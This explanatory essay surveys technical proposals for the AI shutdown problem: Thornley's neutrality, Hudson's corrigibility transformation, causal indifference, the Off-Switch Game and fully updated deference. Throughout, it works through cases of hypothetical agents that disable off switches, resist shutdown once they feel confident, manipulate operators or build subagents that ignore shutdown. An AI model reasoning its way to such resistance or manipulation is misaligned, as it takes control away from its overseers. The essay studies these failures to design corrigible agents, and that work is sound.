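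The designers can choose another scale. To make the agent act as if a short life were half as likely as a long one, they train it to treat an extra $1 in a short life like an extra 50 cents in a long one. Thornley writes that the agent can in this way behave as if it had any probability distribution over shutdown times. He considers it essential that the agent acts as if it can't affect that distribution, though it can still hold accurate beliefs about its power to do so.

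A precursor changes only the probabilities, so it doesn't change the sums. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ therefore ignores precursors, although it may be well prepared for the shutdown times its designers considered likely.

#### Whether such an agent is useful

Thornley argues that these agents stay useful. POST lets designers give the agent almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, including a preference for whatever benefits its user. The agent can also make long-term investments. In his example, an agent managing a bank account can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 in the next step if it is still running. With equal weights on the two trajectory lengths, taking the dollar totals 2 and investing totals 3, so the agent invests.

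Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any given moment. If that chance is low, the person still saves money, makes plans and avoids injuries. A robot with these preferences would wait for the traffic to clear before crossing a road, because the length of its life depends on when it receives the shutdown signal, not on when a car hits it. In his example, crossing at once gives the robot an even chance of 4 units of utility or none, for an average of 2, while waiting guarantees 3.

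Thornley claims an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before the investments pay off. His agent avoids this only if its designers expected an early shutdown when they set the scale. In the bank account example, the chance of a shutdown before the second step is 1 per cent, and investing earns $2.97 on average. If the operator then reaches for the button and the chance rises to 99 per cent, investing earns 3 cents on average, while not investing earns a certain dollar. The agent still invests, because the sums it compares are still 3 and 2.

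It can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of one. Either way, it will earn another $100 if it survives. Honest work brings the user $100 on average and theft brings $3, but the agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whether or not the shutdown comes early. Thornley accepts this as a drawback. He answers that the operators can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, since it won't resist, but that works only for mistakes that people notice and survive.

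#### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's training method reduces the agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues used this kind of reward to train deep reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error with neural networks. The agents moved left, right, up or down through small grids for a limited number of steps.

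Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each possible run length. Usefulness measures how well it performs relative to the length of its run. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both, and Cullen and colleagues concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. The scores show that agents can learn to be neutral between run lengths without giving up performance, but they don't measure how an agent reacts to a warning that its run is about to end.

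### Planning as if every update will fail

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from any goal that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake and converts it into one that accepts updates. An update means a change of goal, and shutdown is a special case. The conversion has three steps:

1. For each action, the agent predicts the total future reward it would get under its original goal. It receives this prediction as its reward straight away and cares about nothing later.
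2. The agent gets a free veto over updates sent through the proper channel. Every action now comes in one version that rejects updates and another that accepts them.
3. Both versions earn the reward predicted for the rejecting version, and the accepting version earns a small bonus on top.

The first step isn't enough, since an action that blocks updates still has a higher predicted reward. The veto removes the reason to block updates, because the agent can reject them without penalty. The bonus then makes the agent accept them.

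Suppose that a task is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch first costs 1, and the operators will ask the agent to stop. With a bonus of 0.5, the four options have these values:

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept updates | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

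The agent with the converted goal does the task, leaves the switch alone and stops when asked. Hudson proves that a converted goal is always corrigible and that the agent loses no performance before the first update signal. The performance result requires that the world respond the same way to the original and converted goals, except possibly in whether updates succeed.

Hudson's definition of corrigibility rules out more than interference. Under it, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if proper signals could no longer change its goal. An agent that lowers its load because a shutdown is coming fails this test, since it would have no reason to lower the load if the shutdown had no effect. The definition therefore includes the broad form of premise 2, so an agent that acts on a warning counts as incorrigible even if it never interferes with the button.

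The conversion cuts the causal graph between the press and the change of goal, whereas do(no press) cuts it between the press and its causes. Hudson's agent predicts what would happen if people pressed the button for their usual reasons and the press then failed to change its goal, so the link between the operator's hand and the press stays intact. Bob's pay and Holtman's compensation work in the same way, since both depend on what the agent could have achieved by carrying on after the press. An agent can therefore ignore the precursors of a press without having to imagine that the operator's hand has no effect on the button.

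Hudson raises this kind of objection to Thornley's proposal. An agent that ignores the real probabilities may base its choice on what it expects in very unlikely cases, which can make it perform badly or resist correction. The bank account example shows how this could happen, since the agent gives up a certain dollar for a 1 per cent chance of three. But Hudson's agent would ignore the warning just as completely and invest too, because it makes the less strange assumption that the shutdown will fail.

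Hudson's conversion relies on the agent's original goal to make a sudden shutdown harmless, so the designers of a crane would have to give it a goal that keeps it from ever leaving a load in a dangerous position. Like Holtman's penalty, such a goal makes the agent take the same precautions every day, and it works only for dangers the designers thought of.

#### Two tests of the conversion

Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach a reward of 32. Each tile has a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down, one through the proper channel and the other through an improper one. The agent can press a button to disable either tile. It should disable the improper tile and accept a proper shutdown. Hudson trained five types of agent with 64 random seeds each and tested them in settings where each tile was either active or already disabled.

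When the proper tile was active, agents with the converted goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs if the improper tile was also active, and in 92 per cent if it was not. Both figures are close to the 90 per cent chance that the proper tile sends a signal. No other type of agent accepted shutdown in as many as 10 per cent of runs. One of these types had no veto over updates but still had a reason to avoid shutdown, and it disabled the proper tile in 62.5 per cent of runs in one setting and 80 per cent in the other.

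In the second test, the agent earns a reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit. An ordinary agent rejected nearly all of these updates, and an agent that could not reject them avoided the supervised fruit. Agents with the converted goal picked fruit whether or not it was supervised, and accepted 98 per cent of updates when fruit was plentiful and 95 per cent when it was scarce. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted 96 per cent when fruit was plentiful but only 74 per cent when it was scarce.

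Hudson also compared each agent's choices with those of an agent trained without any update signals. The agents with the converted goal came closest to matching that agent's choices. This is a fairly direct measure of ignoring, because a perfect match would mean that the prospect of an update didn't affect what the agent did. But the agent triggers these updates itself by picking fruit, so the test includes nothing like the coin or the operator's hand, which signal a press that the agent did nothing to cause.

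## The case for heeding warnings of a press

An agent that sees a hand moving towards its shutdown button might have two reasons to change its plans. First, it can finish or secure dangerous work before the press comes. Second, the movement is evidence that the agent's goal may be mistaken, because the operator may have seen something wrong.

To tell these reasons apart, suppose the agent knows that someone has disconnected the button. The hand can no longer lead to a press, so the agent has nothing to prepare for. But the operator still wants to stop the agent, and if that was evidence of a mistake before, it is equally good evidence now.

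The reasons also conflict with different premises of the argument for ignoring precursors. Preparing for a press conflicts with the premise that an agent should disregard effects on its goals that come through the button. Treating the hand reaching for the button as evidence about the goal is compatible with that premise. It conflicts with the premise that the hand is only a precursor, because the evidence matters whether or not a press follows.

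### Securing dangerous work

Suppose an agent repairs gas pipes. Halfway through each job the pipe is open, and the agent can carry on or fit a temporary cap first. A finished repair is worth 10 without the cap and 6 with it, because fitting the cap takes time. If the operator presses the shutdown button at this stage, the agent stops at once. An uncapped pipe then leaks, which is worth −40, while a capped pipe is worth 0. The operator can't see the cap, so fitting it doesn't change the chance of a press.

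In 10 of every 100 jobs, the operator walks to the button just before the agent has to decide about the cap. A press follows in 9 of those 10 jobs. A press also comes without warning in 1 of the other 90, so the overall chance of a press is 10 per cent.

| Agent | When it fits a cap | Leaks in 100 jobs | Total value of 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-press planner | Never | 10 | 500 |
| Fixed-weight planner (weight of 0.1 on a press) | Always | 0 | 540 |
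| Heeding agent | When the operator walks to the button | 1 | 856 |

The no-press planner considers only the downside of the cap. The fixed-weight planner values a job at 5 without a cap and 5.4 with one, so it always fits a cap. The heeding agent fits one only after a warning and otherwise works at full speed.

The fixed-weight planner has the best safety record, since the heeding agent still causes a leak when a press comes without warning. The heeding agent gets more work done, but this advantage disappears if a leak is bad enough. In the 90 jobs without a warning, leaving off the cap gains 4 in each of the 89 that the agent finishes, or 356 in total, and causes one leak. If a leak does more than 356 in damage, the heeding agent also caps every pipe. Warnings are therefore most useful when precautions sacrifice a lot of value and the damage is serious but not catastrophic.

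The fixed-weight planner also depends on its designers' estimate of how often people will press the button. If they set the weight below one eleventh (about 9 per cent), the planner never fits a cap and causes as many leaks as the no-press planner. The heeding agent does not need that estimate, but it needs accurate forecasts of its own.

A defender of ignoring warnings could have the agent take the precaution after the press instead. If the shutdown goal Ub included capping the pipe before switching off, the agent would need no warning. This works if the operators can wait. But if they press the button because the agent itself is dangerous, they don't want it to keep working until it judges that everything is safe. An agent that heeds warnings can prepare before the press and then stop immediately.

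### A formal standard for accepting shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a standard they call shutdown instructability. In their model, an agent acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent acts again. The outcome has some utility U for the person, and zero is a neutral level. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the person requests a shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
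- **Vigilance.** The person always requests a shutdown when, given what they know, it has a higher expected utility than letting the agent continue. The agent must ensure this, for example by not deceiving the person.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave the person below the neutral level on average: E[U | do(shutdown)] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy has an expected utility of at least zero for the person. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever it would be better, and the agent obeys, so the agent continues only when continuing is at least as good. The policy is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an expected utility of at least zero if the agent is cautious. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that a vigilant person would have no reason to stop it even if its work was harmful.

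Taking fixed precautions is more cautious than heeding warnings. In a hypothetical test of the pipe-repair agents, something outside the model shuts them down halfway through every job. The no-press planner leaves an open pipe each time, for an average of −40. The heeding agent leaves one in 90 jobs out of 100, for an average of −36. Only the fixed-weight planner passes, with an average of zero. The shutdown happens whether or not there is a warning, so the heeding agent gets no credit for knowing when a press is likely.

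Carey and Everitt also point out that a utility-indifferent agent need not preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. Like Holtman's factory agent, it has no use for the equipment if no press comes, so it won't give up even a little to keep it. If the pipe-repair agent could sell its last cap for 1, it would do so even if the operator were already walking to the button. After the press, it would pursue Ub, and the cap would be useful. For the same reason, a utility-indifferent agent may build subagents that ignore shutdown requests.

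### Causal indifference prepares without heeding

Carey and Everitt use the name causal indifference for the design that Taylor discussed, and they give it as the policy that maximises

E[Ua | do(no press)] + E[Ub | do(press)]

An agent with this objective keeps its caps because they are valuable in the second term, and it avoids building subagents that would disobey a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt describe the method as asking the agent to prepare for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to influence it. The formula gives the agent no reason to prepare more when a press becomes more likely, so this preparation is not the same as heeding warnings.

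In the pipe example, suppose a policy fits a cap in a fraction m of jobs. The first term is 10 − 4m, because each cap costs 4 when no press comes. The second is −40(1 − m), because each uncapped pipe leaks when one does. The total is 36m − 30, which gives these scores:

| When the agent fits a cap | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|
| Never | −30 |
| Only when the operator walks to the button | −26.4 |
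| Only when the operator does not walk to the button | 2.4 |
| Always | 6 |

The agent therefore caps every pipe. A policy of fitting caps only when there is no warning scores higher than one that heeds the warning, because most jobs come without a warning. As in the coin game, the score depends on how often the agent prepares, not when. Both terms keep a weight of 1 even if the agent sees the operator walk to the button, so a causally indifferent agent ignores warnings of a press when deciding whether to prepare.

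Indifference also doesn't ensure that a request reflects what the person wants. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants a shutdown half the time, and the agent can earn extra reward by manipulating them, which may keep them from requesting a shutdown they want. Agents with either kind of indifference have no interest in changing the request, but they still manipulate the person for the reward. The person's expected utility is then −1/4. These agents shut down when someone presses the button, but they don't treat a press as information about whether their work is good for anyone.

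### When a wish to stop the agent is evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that does treat a press as information. The robot's only goal is to maximise a person's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It can switch itself off, carry out its plan without letting the person stop it, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

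Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth 10 to the person with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. The person knows which is true and decides correctly. The options then have these expected values:

- **Act without waiting:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait for the person to decide:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. It needs no compensation for a press, because the person presses only when the plan is bad, and the robot then prefers to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

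The person may also make mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting for their decision is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, a robot that favours its plan should wait only if the person's error rate is lower than the chance that the plan is bad. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the plan was good, the error rate would have to be below 5 per cent. A robot that is certain its plan is good never gains by waiting, and loses if the person makes any mistakes.

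Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

They also separate what the robot gains from the person's judgement from what it loses when the person overrules it. Let μ be the average value the robot expects from its plan, and let σ² be the variance of its belief, which they assume follows a normal distribution. The robot's incentive to wait is

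Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The robot does better by waiting for the person's decision when Δ is positive. The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the plan as its value rises. If lightning decided whether to switch off the robot, the slope would be zero, because lightning is equally likely to strike whether the plan is good or bad. Only the loss from corrections, the decisions that overrule the robot's own best guess, would remain. A press is therefore worth deferring to only if it depends on whether the plan is good.

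In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot that is less sure than its evidence justifies is more willing to wait but produces less value for the person. This loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, so the paper does not recommend making the robot as uncertain as possible.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in a later version, where the person first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate their utility. A robot facing a fully rational person never disables its off switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

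#### Acting on a hand before it reaches the button

The robot in the Off-Switch Game waits for a decision, but an agent that is already carrying out its plan may see a warning before the press. Suppose the operator's hand takes a minute to reach the button, and each minute of the plan is worth 10 if the plan is good and −10 if it is bad. The agent again starts 60 per cent sure that the plan is good. Operators reach for the button for 90 per cent of bad plans and 10 per cent of good ones.

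After seeing the hand, the agent should lower its estimate that the plan is good from 60 per cent to about 14 per cent. Carrying on for another minute would then be worth about −7.1 on average and pausing would be worth zero, so the agent should pause before anyone presses the button. The commenter under Taylor's post wanted similar behaviour from an agent that notices an approaching shutdown.

If the pipe-repair agent only prepares for a press, it fits a cap and keeps working until the press comes. An agent that treats the hand as evidence questions the job itself, and has as much reason to pause if the button is broken. Designers need to give the first agent two known goals and let it forecast which will apply, whereas the second needs a goal it is uncertain about and a way to learn that goal from people's behaviour.

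### When the person knows less than the agent

The Off-Switch Game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The person and an AI assistant still share one goal, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, the person wants the assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which type of code it has for the job. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

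| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the person can base the decision only on the version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person switches the assistant off. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the person lets it run. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the person can infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average result rises to 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational, the best policy sometimes gives them no chance to stop the assistant.

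The same payoffs show how an agent could misuse a warning. Suppose the assistant always asks, has legacy code, and can see whether the person reaches for the off switch. The person reaches only on version 1.0, where legacy code is worth 3. On version 2.0, the person doesn't reach and the code is worth −1. An assistant that used the reach only to infer the version would run the code when the person objected and drop it when the person agreed. It would be right about the code's value both times, but it would go against a reasonable request each time.

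Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. But telling the person more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, and the average result is 1. When the person knows the full number, the assistant asks about only one of its two types of code, and the average rises to 4/3.

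They also found cases where an assistant with less information defers less. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, it can always defer. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding another to the set can make it defer less often.

All of these policies maximise the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, and that avoiding shutdown to maximise it could then do harm. Their model covers a single decision and assumes that asking does not itself reduce the payoff. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

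### Fully updated deference

If a robot defers because it is uncertain, it might stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection with an AI that gives a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U1, U2 and U3. The AI believes that people know which is correct. As it starts to pursue U1, it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 is wrong and that U2 and U3 are equally likely.

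Suppose that fully achieving the correct function is worth 10, and that achieving the wrong one instead is worth nothing. A compromise between U2 and U3 is worth 5 under either, and people would achieve 7 on their own after shutting the AI down. The AI's options have these expected values:

- **Pursue U2 or U3 alone:** 5
- **Pursue a compromise:** 5
- **Shut down and leave the choice to people:** 7
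- **Resist shutdown, learn which function is correct and pursue it:** 10, minus the cost of resisting and learning

Without the last option, the AI would shut down, even though it thinks people are less capable than it is. With that option, it resists whenever resisting and learning together reduce utility by less than 3. The AI learns something useful from the programmers' approach, but it can use that information without letting them press the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limit. In their model, the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision about the switch. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide whether to act.

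Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't find out which function is correct. Arbital explains that this would also remove the AI's reason to defer to people. The AI defers only because it believes that their behaviour depends on the correct function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them.

Learning everything available also doesn't guarantee that the AI learns what people really want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to listen to people. Once they tell it the colour is red, it has no further use for them. The essay also reports a debate about the objection, between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer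 Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

#### The reply and its limits

Russell argued that an AI that starts with weak assumptions about what people want and gradually improves on them would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in *The Off-Switch Game*. He also thought having a method for learning human values instead of a list of them was real progress, and compared it to writing down an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

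Defenders of his approach add that an AI that refuses to shut down may be right that shutting down would be worse for people, if its initial beliefs gave some probability to what they really want and it has learned correctly from enough evidence. If it is wrong because its initial beliefs ruled out the truth, the fault lies in those beliefs and not in the idea of deferring under uncertainty. No AI will ever learn everything, so some uncertainty will remain in practice.

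This reply explains where the failure comes from, but people want a shutdown button in case they have made this kind of mistake. Yudkowsky answered that a perfect rule for learning what people want would produce an AI that needs no button, and that an imperfect one would produce an AI that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction. The AI's remaining uncertainty about what people want helps only if it still expects them to do better with it shut down. An AI that foresees how much it could learn by staying on may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

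An example from Carey and Everitt shows how much an agent can lose if its assumptions are wrong. A person wants one of three actions and tells the agent which. The agent can manipulate the person, and it believes it knows how this changes what they say. It gets an expected utility of more than 2/3 by manipulating them and correcting for the change. If its belief is wrong, the result is −2/3. An agent that follows the instruction without manipulating the person gets 2/3 either way. The manipulative agent risks a large loss for a small gain because it trusts its own model of the person more than the instruction.

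### Is the button a command or a message?

The two reasons for heeding a warning rest on different views of what a press does. One view treats the press as a command that changes the agent's goal from Ua to Ub, and the agent has to obey it whatever the reason for the press. On the other view, the press is a message. The agent's goal is always to do what people want, and the press is evidence about what that is. Soares and colleagues pose the shutdown problem in terms of commands, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a press as a message. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* similarly describes an AI that fully shares people's goals as one that would obey commands only in the sense that they give it information about what people want.

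In the original coin game, the press works as a command because it changes which item is worth making. The case for heeding the coin is therefore the same as the case for fitting a cap when the operator walks to the button.

If the press is a message, the payoffs must depend on what people want. Suppose people want either a paperclip, worth 3 to them, or a staple, worth 2, with equal probability. The coin is unrelated to which one they want, so the agent learns nothing about that from seeing it land. The agent therefore always makes a paperclip and earns 1.5 on average. The fixed-weight planner from the original game also makes only paperclips, but it changes its goal when the button goes down. The agent that reads the press as a message keeps its goal, because it knows that the coin alone decided the press.

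| What the agent sees | If a press is a command | If a press is a message |
|---|---|---|
| A coin that decides whether the button will be pressed | A reason to prepare for the new goal | No information about the goal |
| The operator reaching for a working button | A reason to prepare for the new goal | Evidence that the present plan is wrong |
| The operator reaching for a disconnected button | Nothing to prepare for | Evidence that the present plan is wrong |

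An agent that judges every press by the information it carries could also refuse to take part in a drill. Suppose operators sometimes test the off switch by flipping a coin to decide whether to press it. The robot with the 60 per cent chance of a good plan knows that a press in the drill would give it no information about the plan. It therefore disables the switch, because always carrying out the plan has an expected value of 2, while leaving the switch alone means carrying out the plan only half the time, for an expected value of 1.

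The robot would take part in the drill if it believed that people valued obedience for its own sake, or cared enough about the drill succeeding. But then the designers would be relying on the robot to have learned this about them. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that manipulates a person into requesting the opposite of what they want, then disobeys. The person gets the right result if they care only about whether the agent shuts down. If they simply want it to obey, their utility is −1, compared with zero if the agent had shut down.

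Holtman wanted agents to have both a button that works as a command and an ability to learn what people want, so designers don't have to choose between treating a press as a command and treating it as evidence of a mistake. But an agent has a reason to react to the coin only if it treats a press as a command. Someone who wants agents to heed warnings only because a press may reveal a mistake has no objection to an agent that ignores the coin.

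## What goes wrong when an agent ignores the causes of a press

In the coin game, an agent that ignores the coin makes the wrong item half the time. It can lose more if someone offers it a bet on the button, or if people have other ways to stop it. Some of these failures come from ignoring warnings, and others come from the formula designers use to make an agent ignore them.

### An agent that cares only about rare worlds

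Taylor found two failures with the hidden three-sided die that stands in for the causal counterfactual. Call its result X. With a very small probability ε, X is a and the button stays up. With the same probability, X is b and the button goes down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility function is

U = q × [X = a] × Ua + (1 − q) × [X = b] × Ub

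where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In an ordinary world both brackets are 0, so the agent gets the same utility whatever it does there. It still behaves sensibly in ordinary worlds because it can't tell them from the rare ones. If it sees that the button has stayed up, the only worlds that count and fit what it sees are those with X = a, so it pursues Ua. If it sees the button down, it pursues Ub for the same reason.

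The constant q sets the rate at which the agent trades one goal against the other before it sees the button. The two rare results are equally likely, so ε drops out of every comparison. If q is one half, the agent gathers resources that would serve either goal and postpones important decisions until it knows which goal applies. Designers could also set q to the actual probability that the button is not pressed, given how the agent behaves under that q. The agent then follows the channel-ignoring objective.

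### Tickets that almost never pay

Suppose people intend to press the button half the time, and in ordinary worlds they press it exactly when they intend to. Another agent, with ordinary beliefs, offers a ticket that pays 1 if people intend to press the button but no press happens. Assume money is worth the same under Ua and Ub, so the ticket's price counts equally under both goals.

With q = 1/2, the agent values the ticket at 0.25. The ticket pays 0.5 on average when the die holds the button up, because people intended a press in half of those cases, and it pays nothing when the die pushes the button down. In fact, the ticket pays only if the die lands on a and people also intend a press, which has a probability of ε/2. If ε is one in a million, the ticket is worth one two-millionth.

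The agent makes the same mistake about every combination of intention and press:

| The ticket pays 1 if | Value to the agent | Approximate true value |
|---|---|---|
| People intend a press and it happens | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| People intend a press and it doesn't happen | 0.25 | 0 |
| People don't intend a press and one happens | 0.25 | 0 |
| People don't intend a press and none happens | 0.25 | 0.5 |

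The other agent can sell it the two worthless tickets for almost 0.5 and buy the two good ones from it for slightly more than 0.5. The two good tickets almost always pay a total of 1, so the other agent gains nearly 1 per round and can repeat the trade or raise the stakes.

The figure of 0.25 depends on the assumption about money. If money had no value under the shutdown goal, the agent would ignore the price in worlds where the button is pressed and would pay up to 0.5 for the first worthless ticket.

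A crane agent could make the same mistake as the trader by buying equipment that is useful only if the operator tries to stop the agent and the button stays up. The cause is the same as in the coin game, where half the weight fell on combinations that never occur.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes a later design with the same weakness. It builds an agent from two subagents, one for each goal, which must agree on every action. Each subagent plans as if something outside the causal graph had set the button in its favour. A commenter objected that the whole agent would bet heavily that the button's state doesn't depend on whether people press it, and would lose money to any agent that knew it did.

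The reply in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* was that this isn't necessarily a deal-breaker, because corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways, though nobody had shown that this particular inefficiency is necessary. The reply also suggested adding a third subagent that uses the true model of the world and cares only about making money from the others' bets. This would correct the odds, but the third subagent might have its own reason to influence the button, a question the reply left open.

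### Planning for a button that fails

Taylor credits the second problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the worlds with X = a, some people try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and try to stop the agent by other means, which reduces Ua. These worlds determine half of the agent's plans, so the agent has a reason to prevent that resistance beforehand.

Suppose normal running is worth 10 under Ua. People intend to press the button half the time, and if they find it stuck, they always stop the agent some other way, which reduces the 10 to 0. By giving up 1 under either goal, the agent can ensure in advance that they won't stop it another way.

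- In the no-press term, doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and preventing resistance is worth 10 − 1 = 9.
- In the press term, preventing resistance loses 1 and gains nothing.

With q = 1/2, prevention raises the agent's score by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. In general, the most utility the agent will give up for prevention is q times the probability that people intend a press times the utility it would lose to their resistance. Here that limit is 2.5. The true benefit of prevention is close to zero because the button almost never fails.

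When the operator's hand moves, this agent still treats the button as set from outside, but it learns that the operator wants to stop it and takes this as a warning of resistance. If the movement makes the agent certain that the operator wants to stop it, the most it will give up to prevent resistance rises from 2.5 to 5. The designers wanted the hand to make no difference, but it makes the agent more willing to act against the people who might stop it.

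People's wish to stop the agent is no longer a pure precursor in these worlds, because it affects Ua without going through the button. Taylor considered telling people not to try to stop the agent by other means if the button fails, but thought this would be brittle and unrealistic. She would have preferred a form of utility indifference that doesn't use causal counterfactuals, but wasn't sure that one exists.

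### Two games with no warning in them

An agent can also do badly on the channel-ignoring objective when it has no warning to ignore. *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives a game with four actions, where the payoff depends on the action and on whether a press occurs:

| Action | Does a press occur? | Payoff without a press | Payoff with a press | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
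| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button, whereas the channel-ignoring agent never settles on one action. If it always shut down, nobody would press the button, and with the button fixed as unpressed, it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it always made 10 paperclips, people would press the button, and with the button fixed as pressed, it would have done better to shut down. The other two actions fail in a similar way.

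To find the mixture, let p be the probability of a press. Shutting down scores 10p and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p), so their scores are equal when p is one half. The agent makes p one half by choosing each of these two actions half the time. Both then score 5, while pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5.

The agent's true utility is 0, because the button is never pressed when it shuts down and always pressed when it makes paperclips. The score of 5 comes entirely from combinations of action and button state that never occur. The missing arrow here runs from the agent's own action to the button.

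An agent that leaves the button alone can't earn more than 0 in this game, because the only actions with a positive true payoff are pressing the button and destroying it. The result of 0 is therefore not as bad for the objective as it looks. The objective does give a misleading score, but the agent doesn't miss anything its designers would have wanted it to take.

#### The ten-step version

In a longer game, the agent has ten steps. In each step it can make a paperclip, shut down for the rest of the game, press the button or destroy the button. People press the button once the agent has made 8 paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. The payoff is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if it is.

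In the post's proposed solution, the agent makes 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, then shuts down, which scores 5. A commenter found a better response to the same probability of a press. The agent makes 8 paperclips and looks at the button, then shuts down if people have pressed it and makes 2 more if they haven't. This scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the proposed solution fails the objective's test.

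The corrected solution allows the agent to react to the press. Let p again be the probability of a press. The two plans that matter have these scores:

- **Shut down at once:** 10p
- **Make paperclips until a press or the end of the game:** 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

They are equal when p = 5/9, so the agent makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9. Its score is 50/9, or about 5.6. Its true utility is 10/9, or about 1.1, because making paperclips leads to a press and earns 2, while shutting down at once earns nothing.

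This time the channel-ignoring agent does earn less than a no-press planner, because its weights have to match its own behaviour. The no-press planner sets out to make 10 paperclips, stops when people press the button, and earns 2 every time. It leaves the button alone and has no need to randomise. Neither agent gets any outside warning, so heeding precursors would not fix the loss.

A more serious defect in the post's original version was that it also accepted a mixture in which the agent makes 7 paperclips half the time and 10 the other half, so that the agent keeps working after the press. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this and couldn't find a reflectively consistent one.

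### A proof that two reasonable conditions conflict

Bad bets don't depend on the die. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that some kind of bad bet follows from indifference itself. The proof concerns an agent with a utility function U and an event to which it should be indifferent, such as a press. It uses two conditions:

- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected utility than another in the worlds where the event happens, and also in the worlds where it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.
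- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

An agent that breaks the first condition is willing to lose utility in both kinds of world to change how likely the event is. The condition therefore captures part of Soares and colleagues' requirements that an agent have no reason to prevent or cause a press. The second condition captures part of their requirement that the agent otherwise maximise its normal utility.

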